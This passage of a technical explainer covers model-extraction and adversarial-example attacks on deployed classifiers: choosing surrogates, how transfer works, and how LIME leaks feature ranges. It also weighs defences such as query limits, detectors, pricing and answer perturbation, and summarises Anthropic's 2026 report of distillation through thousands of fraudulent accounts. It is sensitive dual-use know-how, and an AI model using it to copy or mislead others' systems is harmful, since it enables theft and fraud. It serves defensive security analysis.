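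Rankings gave no systematic advantage. Average fidelity was 0.16 points lower with SHAP's rankings than with random features, and 0.64 points lower with LIME's, but chance could explain both differences. Individual results varied widely. On a mushroom data set, SHAP's rankings raised fidelity by 9.8 points for a decision tree but lowered it by 11.2 for a logistic regression.

LIME's explanations also help an attacker choose which values to query. By default, LIME divides each numerical feature into four ranges at its quartiles, so an explanation might give an applicant's income as between 24,000 and 38,000. The attacker can then send applications with incomes just outside that range. Choosing queries this way, rather than taking small steps from the applicant's current values, raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points on a data set about crops.

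The attacker can calculate these values without the service's help, because quartiles describe the data and not the target. Magara and colleagues did this with the attacker's own records and got the same gains on average. For two of the crop targets, one record per class was enough. Hiding LIME's ranges reduced Autolycus's fidelity to the logistic regression on crops from 80.4% to 39.5%, but CUTPURSE reached 91.6% without any explanations.

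The attacker's own records need to cover the target's classes reasonably well. When they contained only 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of the 10 handwritten digits in another data set, the service's values gave 5.4 points more fidelity on average. Quartiles are meaningless for categories because their numerical codes have no natural order, and CUTPURSE did 2.5 points worse than Autolycus on the two purely categorical data sets. The loan attacker could use this method for income and debt, taking quartiles from the 500 applications without using any queries, but would need another way to vary features such as type of employment.

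## Simple surrogates for finding adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier puts it in a different class. The dishonest loan broker described earlier uses a surrogate to find such alterations. An alteration transfers if it also changes the lender's answer.

For adversarial examples to transfer, the surrogate's decision has to change when inputs are altered in the same directions that change the target's decision. High fidelity doesn't guarantee this, because it measures agreement on unaltered inputs.

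### A worse copy with a better direction

Suppose a lender scores applicants' income and savings from 0 to 1, and all combinations of scores are equally common. The lender accepts everyone with an income score above 0.5 and ignores savings. A flexible surrogate has the right income threshold, but it also accepts anyone whose savings score falls in one of ten bands, each 0.004 wide and centred on 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A simple surrogate ignores savings but puts the income threshold at 0.6.

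| Surrogate | Fidelity | Smallest change that makes the surrogate accept a rejected applicant | Lender's answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 98% | Usually a shift in savings of less than 0.05 | Still a rejection |
| Simple | 90% | A rise in income to just above 0.6 | Acceptance |

The flexible surrogate disagrees with the lender on only 2% of applicants. But for more than nine in ten of the applicants that both models reject, the nearest point the surrogate accepts is in one of the false bands, so the change fails on the lender, which doesn't use savings. Every change computed on the simple surrogate works on the lender, even though that surrogate's fidelity is eight percentage points lower.

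The gradient of a model's score is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. The simple surrogate's gradient always points towards higher income, as the lender's does. The flexible surrogate's gradient points along savings when the input is close to a false band, but changing savings doesn't raise the lender's score.

### Digit classifiers at Amazon and Google

The best-known evidence for using simple surrogates to find adversarial examples comes from *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016). The researchers uploaded a data set of handwritten digits to machine-learning services run by Amazon and Google, and each service trained a classifier that was about 92% accurate. They then targeted these classifiers using only their hard labels. They began with 100 digits, generated further queries from those, and trained both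 a logistic regression and a neural network as surrogates. They used each surrogate to alter 10,000 test digits. The table shows how many of the altered digits the target misclassified.

| Target | Queries | Logistic regression surrogate | Neural network surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 800 | 96.19% | 87.44% |
| Amazon | 2,000 | 95.83% | 95.68% |
| Amazon | 6,400 | 96.43% | 96.78% |
| Google | 800 | 88.94% | 84.50% |
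| Google | 2,000 | 97.72% | 91.57% |
| Google | 6,400 | 92.05% | 97.17% |

With 800 queries, logistic regression led the network by almost nine points against Amazon and by more than four against Google. With 6,400, the network matched logistic regression against Amazon and led by five points against Google. The capacity argument predicts this kind of crossover, although these results measure transfer, not fidelity. The results for 2,000 queries aren't directly comparable, because the researchers chose those queries with an improved method.

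Low capacity is only one possible reason for the early lead. Another is that the simple surrogate was the same type of model as the Amazon target, since Amazon's documentation stated that its service trained logistic regressions. Google had not disclosed its method. "Simple" is also relative, since a logistic regression that sorts 784-pixel images into ten classes has more than 7,800 parameters, nearly ten for each of the 800 labels.

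The logistic regression surrogates were usually worse copies than the neural network surrogates. Papernot and colleagues measured fidelity to five classifiers they had trained, using the improved query method and a few thousand queries. With a neural network as the target, the logistic regression surrogate agreed with it on 67.9% of test digits, compared with 82.9% for the network surrogate. Even with a logistic regression as the target, the logistic regression surrogate agreed on only 78.9%, compared with 83.3% for the network. It had higher fidelity than the network on only one target, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with the widest-margin flat boundary. If the surrogates ranked the same way against Amazon's classifier, adversarial examples from the lower-fidelity surrogate transferred at least as well.

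The headline rates somewhat overstate how well the attacks worked. The targets misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits, and the alterations were easy to see, changing each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white. The targets were also unusually easy to mislead. In tests with somewhat smaller changes, digits altered using a logistic regression misled an SVM 91% of the time and a decision tree 87%, but no surrogate of any kind misled a neural network with more than 38% of its altered digits.

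Larger surrogates can work against neural targets. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used a neural surrogate to attack a neural network hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. The network misclassified 84.24% of the altered inputs. They reported that the type, number and size of the surrogate's layers had relatively little effect on success. They also noticed that their surrogates' gradients correlated with the targets' gradients, which later work used to explain why adversarial examples made on a surrogate also fool the target.

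### What makes an alteration transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the target's loss, which is higher the more wrong its output is. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at some input, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same input. A small change δ raises the target's loss by about δ·g. The attacker doesn't know g, so the best available choice is a step of length ε in the direction of ĝ. If θ is the angle between the two gradients, then

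increase in the target's loss ≈ ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

The size of the target's gradient, ‖g‖, limits what any attacker, even one who knows the target's parameters, can achieve with a change of a given length. It does not depend on the surrogate, but strongly regularising the target tends to reduce it. In slides for a 2019 conference talk, Demontis and colleagues give an average gradient size of 0.16 for a weakly regularised SVM with a curved boundary and 0.08 for a strongly regularised one.

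The attacker's choice of surrogate affects the attack through cos θ, the alignment between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. It is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the alteration makes the target more confident in its original answer. An attacker without access to the target's gradient can't measure the alignment, and so can only choose a kind of surrogate that tends to align well.

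Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity, which isn't in the formula because it concerns how stable the surrogate is. Suppose the attacker trained the surrogate again on a different sample from the same population. Its loss ℓ at a given altered input would come out differently, and the variance over such samples is

V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

If V is large, the attacker has probably found an input that exploits a chance feature of one training set. The false savings bands are an example, since a new set of queries would put them somewhere else. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* describes the problem as overfitting by the altered inputs themselves. These inputs almost always succeed less often against other models than against the model used to compute them, which suggests that they are fitted too closely to that model.

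### Weak and strong regularisation

To test this account, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They used five kinds of surrogate, each in a weakly and a strongly regularised version, to attack 12 targets. They trained the surrogates on up to 5,900 digits that were not used to train the targets. The table shows the targets' average error on digits with alterations equivalent in size to changing every pixel by 7% of its range. On unaltered digits, the targets' error was between 1% and 3%.

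| Surrogate | Weak, 1,180 digits | Strong, 1,180 digits | Weak, 5,900 digits | Strong, 5,900 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 41% | 64% | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 51% | 57% | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier (linear) | 18% | 39% | 21% | 43% |
| SVM with a curved boundary | 57% | 64% | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network with two hidden layers | 55% | 58% | 56% | 66% |

The strongly regularised version transferred better in all ten comparisons. The type of surrogate had a less consistent effect. A strongly regularised neural network did better than a strongly regularised logistic regression, so these results are stronger evidence for regularisation than for linear models.

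A surrogate can copy a classifier well and still be poor for finding adversarial examples against it. When the target was a weakly regularised linear SVM, adversarial examples made on a surrogate of exactly the same kind, trained on 5,900 other digits, fooled it only 27% of the time. Those made on a strongly regularised SVM fooled it 80% of the time. The target and the matching surrogate were both about 97% accurate, so they agreed on at least 94% of ordinary digits, which made the surrogate a good copy by the usual measure. But its gradient alignment with the target was only 0.14, compared with 0.32 for the strongly regularised surrogate.

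Models can agree this well and still have such different gradients because real inputs don't vary in every direction. Suppose a loan application asks for monthly and annual income, and after scaling the two numbers are equal for every honest applicant. The lender puts a weight of 1 on annual income and 0 on monthly income. Any surrogate whose weights add up to 1 gives the same answers as the lender on honest applications, so nobody can tell from those answers which surrogate has the lender's weights.

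| Weight on annual income | Weight on monthly income | Fidelity on honest applications | Alignment with the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4 | 100% | 0.78 |
| −4 | 5 | 100% | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.71 |

Without a penalty, training from random starting weights could end at any of these. A penalty on large weights selects the last one, whose alignment is 0.71 whichever of the two numbers the lender uses. Images have hundreds of pixels that vary together, so an unpenalised surrogate can be misaligned in many more ways.

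Stopping training early should have a similar effect. If a logistic regression starts with its weights at zero and is trained on equal numbers of accepted and rejected applicants, its first training step points from the average rejected applicant to the average accepted one. These averages change little from one sample of 500 to another. Training to the end moves the boundary towards the one with the widest margin, which depends on the few applicants closest to the boundary. An undertrained surrogate may therefore have lower fidelity but a more stable gradient.

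Strong regularisation had an average advantage in the table of 12 points with 1,180 digits and 22 points with 5,900. Overfitting caused by a shortage of labels should have produced the opposite pattern, so the results don't show that strong regularisation matters most when labels are scarce. The advantage may have grown because the SVMs and logistic regressions combined a fixed penalty with the total loss over all training digits, so the same setting regularised less as the number of digits grew. The surrogates also learned from true labels, without querying the targets, so the experiment tested which models transfer and is little help in deciding how to use 500 queries.

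Strongly regularised surrogates also worked better on Android malware, where Demontis and colleagues could only add features to a malicious app, to avoid breaking it. The difference between strongly and weakly regularised surrogates was statistically significant for all five kinds of surrogate.

Random forests, by contrast, misclassified about half of the altered digits whichever surrogate the researchers used. Some of their trees had pixel thresholds as low as 0.002, so a barely visible change was enough to cross them. The forests were much harder to mislead in the malware experiment, where an alteration changed only a few features and seldom affected enough trees to change the forest's prediction. If the lender uses a forest, the position of its thresholds may matter more than the attacker's choice of surrogate.

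Strong regularisation has a drawback for attackers, because misleading a smoother surrogate takes a larger change to the input. For one digit, the smallest sufficient change was 1.7 units on the strongly regularised linear SVM and 0.45 on the weakly regularised one. The larger change is more likely to transfer, but it is also easier to notice.

The advice doesn't extend to poisoning, where the attacker inserts harmful examples into the target's training data. Demontis and colleagues found that the best surrogates for poisoning generally matched the target's level of regularisation. In an experiment with photographs of faces and only 300 training examples, there was no significant difference between strong and weak regularisation for most kinds of surrogate.

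### Surrogate size against commercial services

The evidence on the surrogate's size is much less clear. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked image-recognition services run by Alibaba, Amazon, Baidu and Google. They note that the most complex surrogate used by Demontis and colleagues was a small network. In Mao and colleagues' task, which was to sort photographs into ten classes, a network of that design was about 15% accurate, barely better than guessing. A surrogate that can't do the task is too simple, even if it is smooth.

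Mao and colleagues tested 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and way of altering images, each on the same 200 photographs. On average, the services misclassified between 6% and 23% of the altered photographs, far below the rates for digit classifiers in 2016. The researchers then compared surrogates with different numbers of layers.

| Surrogates | Target | Effect of depth on the misclassification rate |
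|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 34 and 50 | Four services, objects | No detectable difference |
| ResNet-18, 34 and 50 | Three services, gender in photographs of faces | ResNet-50 about two points below ResNet-18 |
| ResNet-18, 34 and 50 | The researchers' own VGG-16, objects | ResNet-34 better than both others |
| VGG-11, 13, 16 and 19 | Four services, objects | VGG-16 about eight points above VGG-11, the others level with it |

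They conclude that the effect of size is non-monotonic, meaning a medium-sized surrogate can beat both smaller and larger ones. The table supports a weaker claim, since the smallest surrogate did best on faces, a medium one did best in two other tests, and size made no difference in the fourth. The VGG-16 result is the largest, but it may reflect that particular network if the researchers trained only one surrogate of each depth. In the object task, the service, the training method and the way of altering images together explained 89.9% of the variation in misclassification rates, and adding depth did not change that figure.

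More accurate surrogates weren't always better for finding adversarial examples either. Pretraining raised the surrogates' accuracy by about five points, but it lowered the misclassification rate on objects by about two points and raised it on faces by between one and two.

These findings contradict those of Demontis and colleagues less directly than Mao and colleagues suggest. Demontis and colleagues varied regularisation within one kind of model and warned against comparing complexity across different learning algorithms. Mao and colleagues counted layers and parameters, and did not measure the variance of the surrogates' loss because that would have taken too much computation. A deep network with a smooth loss and a shallow one with a jagged loss would fit both sets of results. Smoothness is therefore a more plausible guide to transfer than size, though neither experiment varied the two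 independently.

Studies are also hard to compare because they use different targets, alterations and measures. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) say that research on transferable adversarial images lacks a systematic evaluation. For tabular data, the 2025 experiment by Djilani and colleagues on credit records didn't vary the surrogates' regularisation or limit them to a few hundred of the target's answers. The loan attacker would need a test that did both. Until there is one, a strong penalty is a reasonable choice for an attacker who wants transfer, since it uses no extra queries. But the evidence doesn't favour logistic regression over a well-regularised network when the lender's model is unknown.

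## What a limit on queries protects

A provider that knows about overfitting might think a query limit is a complete defence. The lender's classifier is complicated, so only a flexible surrogate could represent it, and a flexible surrogate trained on few labels is likely to overfit. By this reasoning, limiting queries keeps the labels few and so prevents anyone from making a good copy.

The premises may all be true, but they apply only to flexible surrogates, while the conclusion is about all surrogates. In the earlier illustrative example, the flexible surrogate reached 69.0% fidelity with 500 labels, and the simple one reached 91.9%. A lender that tested only the flexible surrogate would wrongly conclude that a limit of 500 queries was safe.

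The lender needs to know the best result that any attack can achieve within the limit. If F_m(n) is the average fidelity of attack m with up to n queries, that is

F*(n) = maximum over m of F_m(n)

F* can't fall as n grows, because an attacker can always leave queries unused. It also starts above zero. If the lender accepts 85% of applicants, a surrogate that accepts everyone has 85% fidelity without using any queries, so no limit can prevent harm that begins at a lower fidelity.

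### Where few answers are enough

An attacker can also keep a flexible surrogate and get the missing information from a source other than queries. Jagielski and colleagues reached 88.8% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with 250 queries by using unlabelled photographs from the target's own training set. A query limit restricts only the information an attacker gets from the target's answers, so it has no effect on what the attacker already knows.

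Some classifiers can also be copied with few queries because they are nearly linear. If the lender uses logistic regression on 20 features, the theoretical rates imply that an attacker needs roughly 420 random queries or 91 well-chosen ones to reach 95% fidelity. Much larger systems can be linear too. Gaikwad points out that providers increasingly build classifiers by adding a final layer to a frozen language model, so the boundary is linear in the features the language model computes. The language model in Gaikwad's text experiments turns each text into 384 numbers. An attacker who has the same language model needs to find only 385 parameters, which by the same rates takes about 7,700 random queries or 1,700 well-chosen ones.

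Finally, an attacker may need only a partial copy. A dishonest broker with one client can keep 19 features fixed and vary only income. If acceptance depends on a single income threshold between 0 and 100,000, seven queries locate it to within about 800. The broker still knows almost nothing about how the lender treats other people, so fidelity across all applicants would be low, but the lender has already been harmed. Similarly, a competitor interested only in self-employed applicants can use every query on them.

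### Attacks without real data

A limit works much better against attackers who have neither real inputs nor a pretrained model. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, attack image classifiers under these conditions, using only hard labels. Their attacker trains two surrogates and a generator, which is a network that turns random numbers into images. The attack repeats two steps:

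1. Adjust the generator to produce images on which the surrogates disagree, while keeping the classes balanced.
2. Send new images to the target, then train both surrogates on the answers and on a sample of earlier ones.

When the surrogates disagree on an image, the target's label always corrects at least one of them. But the generator was never trained on real photographs, so the surrogates learn only indirectly how the target treats real images, by matching it on the generator's strange ones.

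| Data set | Queries | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.2 million | 95.1% | 90.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2 million | 96.5% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 million | 95.6% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 million | 77.3% | 56.4% |

An account limited to 1,000 queries a day would need 27 years to send 10 million. These attackers also have no real photographs to test the surrogate on, so they can't tell when to stop. In one run of an earlier attack, Nguyen and colleagues found that the surrogate's accuracy was 51.4% after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million.

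Their CIFAR-10 surrogate reached about 75% accuracy after 2 million queries, and they suggest that providers set rate limits with this in mind. But a limit near 2 million would be far too high, since Oliynyk and colleagues reached 74.3% accuracy against a similarly accurate target with only 5,000 queries. They also call their attack data-free, although its images came from a publicly available generator trained on real ones. With 10,000 queries, their surrogate's fidelity was 78.6%.

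Even this protection is lost when the target is linear, because an attacker can locate a flat boundary with made-up applicants. A query limit in the hundreds of thousands therefore stops only attackers who know very little and face a complicated target.

### Setting a limit

A provider can estimate a safe limit by attacking its own model:

1. Name the harm, and the fidelity at which it begins.
2. Decide what a realistic attacker would have, including real inputs, pretrained models and the form of the answers.
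3. Measure fidelity at several query budgets with a linear surrogate, a tree, a small neural network and a pretrained model. Repeat each attack with different queries and random seeds.
4. Take the highest fidelity at each budget.
5. Set the limit below the budget at which this highest curve reaches the harmful level.

The provider can follow the same steps using accuracy instead of fidelity if the harm is a rival service, or transfer if the harm is altered applications.

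*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which is about language models, argues for treating the number of queries separately from the number of distinct inputs, because their costs differ greatly. An attacker who has only 200 real applications and can't make up plausible ones gains little from a limit of 500 queries instead of 200, since resending the same ones reveals nothing new.

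*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark for language models, offers a useful design for these measurements. It trains new surrogates at each query budget, using each attack's own method for choosing queries and training, and evaluates them all under the same conditions. A provider that gave every surrogate random queries would underestimate an attack that depends on choosing them well.

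Suppose the lender decides that harm begins at a fidelity of 90%. The figures below are invented.

| Queries | Logistic regression | Tree | Small network, from scratch | Pretrained model | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 71% | 60% | 77% | 80% |
| 250 | 86% | 76% | 66% | 85% | 86% |
| 500 | 89% | 80% | 72% | 91% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 84% | 79% | 93% | 93% |
| 2,500 | 92% | 87% | 88% | 95% | 95% |
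| 5,000 | 92% | 88% | 93% | 96% | 96% |

The highest curve crosses 90% between 250 and 500 queries, so the lender should allow no more than 250. If it had tested only the network trained from scratch, it would have seen that surrogate cross 90% between 2,500 and 5,000 and set the limit at 2,500, ten times too high. An attacker with a pretrained model would then reach 95%. If the lender had tested only logistic regression, it would have set the limit at 500, which is also too high because the pretrained model already reaches 91% there.

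These figures are averages, and some attacks will do better. If fidelity at 250 queries averages 86% with a standard deviation of three points and follows a bell curve, about 9% of attacks will reach 90%. A lender that expects many attackers should therefore set the limit by a high percentile of fidelity, which takes many more repetitions to estimate than the average. An attack the lender didn't think of may also beat every surrogate in the table, so it makes sense to leave a margin and repeat the test when better pretrained models appear.

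The limit has to cover the whole time the classifier is in use. A limit of 250 queries a month allows 3,000 in a year, and in the table an attacker passes 90% in the second month. Replacing the classifier makes the attacker's old labels less useful only to the extent that the new classifier decides differently. If the two versions agree on 97% of applicants, about 97% of the old labels are still correct.

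A safe limit may also be too low for honest customers. A mortgage broker who submits 400 real applications a month would use up a total limit of 250 queries in less than three weeks. The lender would then have to make exceptions for customers it has vetted, accept the risk of someone making a good copy of its model, or rely on other defences.

### Many accounts, one attacker

A limit usually applies to each account, but an attacker can open several and train one surrogate on all the answers. If harm begins at N total queries, a limit of T per account is enough only when the attacker has fewer than N/T accounts. In the invented example, two accounts with 250 queries each give the attacker 500 answers, and the surrogate trained on them reaches 91% fidelity. To stop an attacker with ten accounts, the lender would have to cut the limit to about 25 queries per account.

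*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for models that generate text or images. An attacker with K accounts and T queries per account gets KT answers, and a standard bound on the difference between training loss and expected loss on new data shrinks as 1/√(KT). These models use random numbers to produce each answer, so the provider can make the answers to different accounts overlap by using the same random numbers for accounts that ask similar questions. In the simplest version of this defence, every account receives the same sequence of outputs, so the bound shrinks only as 1/√T and extra accounts add nothing. Someone with a single account notices no difference.

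This can't protect the loan classifier, which uses no random numbers and so already gives every account the same answer to the same application. The attacker can send different applications from each account.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes pooled accounts on a very large scale. In this statement from February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's outputs to improve their own models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them as follows:

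- MiniMax: over 13 million exchanges
- Moonshot AI: over 3.4 million
- DeepSeek: over 150,000

The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a limit of 1,000 would have allowed. But Moonshot made far more per account. Anthropic says it used hundreds of accounts, which implies an average of at least 3,400 exchanges each, so the same limit would have forced it to open several times as many. New accounts seem to have been easy to get. According to the statement, the companies bought access from resellers who replaced banned accounts with new ones, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. That network also mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made them harder to spot.

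These are a provider's claims about its competitors, although it says that internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, other companies' observations support them. The numbers are also weak evidence of how many queries it takes to copy a classifier. A language model returns long texts, so one exchange can carry far more information than a hard label. The companies allegedly wanted their models to acquire abilities such as coding and using software tools, which didn't require matching Claude's answer to every question. The weakness of limits per account does carry over to the loan classifier.

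A provider can make extra accounts harder to open by checking who applies for them. Anthropic says it tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, which attackers had exploited most often. A lender that deals only with registered brokers could apply stricter checks. However, checks also delay honest applicants, and several brokers might still share the answers they receive.

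### Detecting unusual queries

A provider can look for suspicious queries instead of counting them. Diao and colleagues describe PRADA, a 2019 method that raises an alarm when the distribution of an account's successive queries differs from that of ordinary users. They argue that an attacker can evade this and later detectors by spreading the queries over many accounts, so that each looks ordinary.

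Realistic queries are hard to detect even when they all come from one account. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that a monitor should usually not flag queries that resemble the target's normal inputs, because doing so would also harm honest users. Old loan applications, for example, look exactly like ordinary business. False alarms matter most when attackers are rare. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and a detector catches 90% of attackers but also flags 1% of honest users. More than nine in ten flagged accounts would then belong to honest users.

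Detection has had some success against large campaigns. Anthropic reports that it discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that synchronised traffic and shared payment methods exposed DeepSeek's accounts. An attack with 500 loan applications would leave much less evidence.

Detectors can still make a limit more effective. An attacker searching for the boundary submits many applications that differ in only one feature, which looks suspicious. If the attacker goes back to random real applications to avoid detection, copying the logistic regression lender's model takes about 420 queries instead of 91, so a limit of 250 offers some protection.

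### Charging more

At Google's 2016 minimum price, the 10 million queries in an attack that uses no real data would cost $5,000, while the loan attacker's 500 queries would cost 25 cents. To make the loan attack cost $1,000, the lender would have to charge $2 per query, and the honest broker with 400 applications a month would pay $800 a month. A price per query that rises with the number of queries would spare small customers, but attackers could avoid the higher rates by splitting their queries between accounts.

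Laboratory experiments can measure how many queries it takes to copy a classifier, but whether the price of those queries deters anyone depends on how much the copy is worth to them. A competitor might gladly pay $1,000 for a good imitation of a lender's classifier.

### Altering the answers

A provider can also change its answers to make them less useful for training. This has little effect on honest users when the service returns probabilities, because small changes rarely alter the predicted class. When the service returns only hard labels, every change gives a user a different decision. As described earlier, changing about 1% of labels barely affected the surrogates of Oliynyk and colleagues.

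*MISLEADER* tries to avoid this conflict by replacing the target with three new networks of different architectures and averaging their probabilities. The provider trains each network against a simulated attacker, which learns from the network's outputs on cropped, mirrored and recoloured training images. The provider then updates the network to keep its outputs close to the original target's on ordinary images while making the simulated attacker's predictions worse.

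The experiments used two attacks that need no real data, one with 20 million soft-label queries and the other with 8 million hard-label queries. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

| Defence | Attack with soft labels | Attack with hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 84.7% |
| Random changes to the probabilities | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| *MISLEADER* | 40.7% | 71.0% |

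The defence lowered the surrogate's accuracy by almost 47 points when the attacker saw probabilities, but by less than 14 when the attacker saw only classes, as the loan attacker does. The service's own accuracy rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.5%, so honest users lost nothing on average. If the surrogate is 71.0% accurate and the service is 95.5% accurate, fidelity must be between 66.5% and 75.5%.

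These results are for attackers who can make millions of queries but have no photographs, and an ordinary query limit would stop them anyway. The results don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker with 500 real inputs and a simple or pretrained surrogate. The attackers also didn't adapt their methods to the defence, and *MISLEADER* leaves that case to future work.

Tests of defences that alter a language model's answers have the same weakness. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, researchers have tested these defences only against a narrow range of attackers. The paper cites a study in which the defences worked significantly less well when the attacker gave more weight to the answers that seemed most useful for learning. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* includes a test for this problem that compares surrogates trained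 on the protected answers with surrogates trained on the attacker's rewrites of those answers.

Altered answers and limits can reinforce each other. If the lender flips answers at random, the attacker can send each application three times and take the majority answer, but a limit of 250 queries then leaves only 83 different applications. However, random flips would also let honest applicants resubmit until they get the answer they want.

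The lender can instead withhold some decisions by referring applications for manual review, but the best rule depends on which harm it wants to prevent. Gaikwad considers an attacker who already knows the classifier and wants an application accepted just inside the boundary. Referring every application near the boundary blocks all such attempts, whereas referring a random 30% lets 70% of them through. But as described earlier, referrals near the boundary can help someone who is still trying to copy the classifier. Gaikwad shows that no mixture of the two rules gives the best protection against both attackers when labels alone reveal little about the boundary's position.
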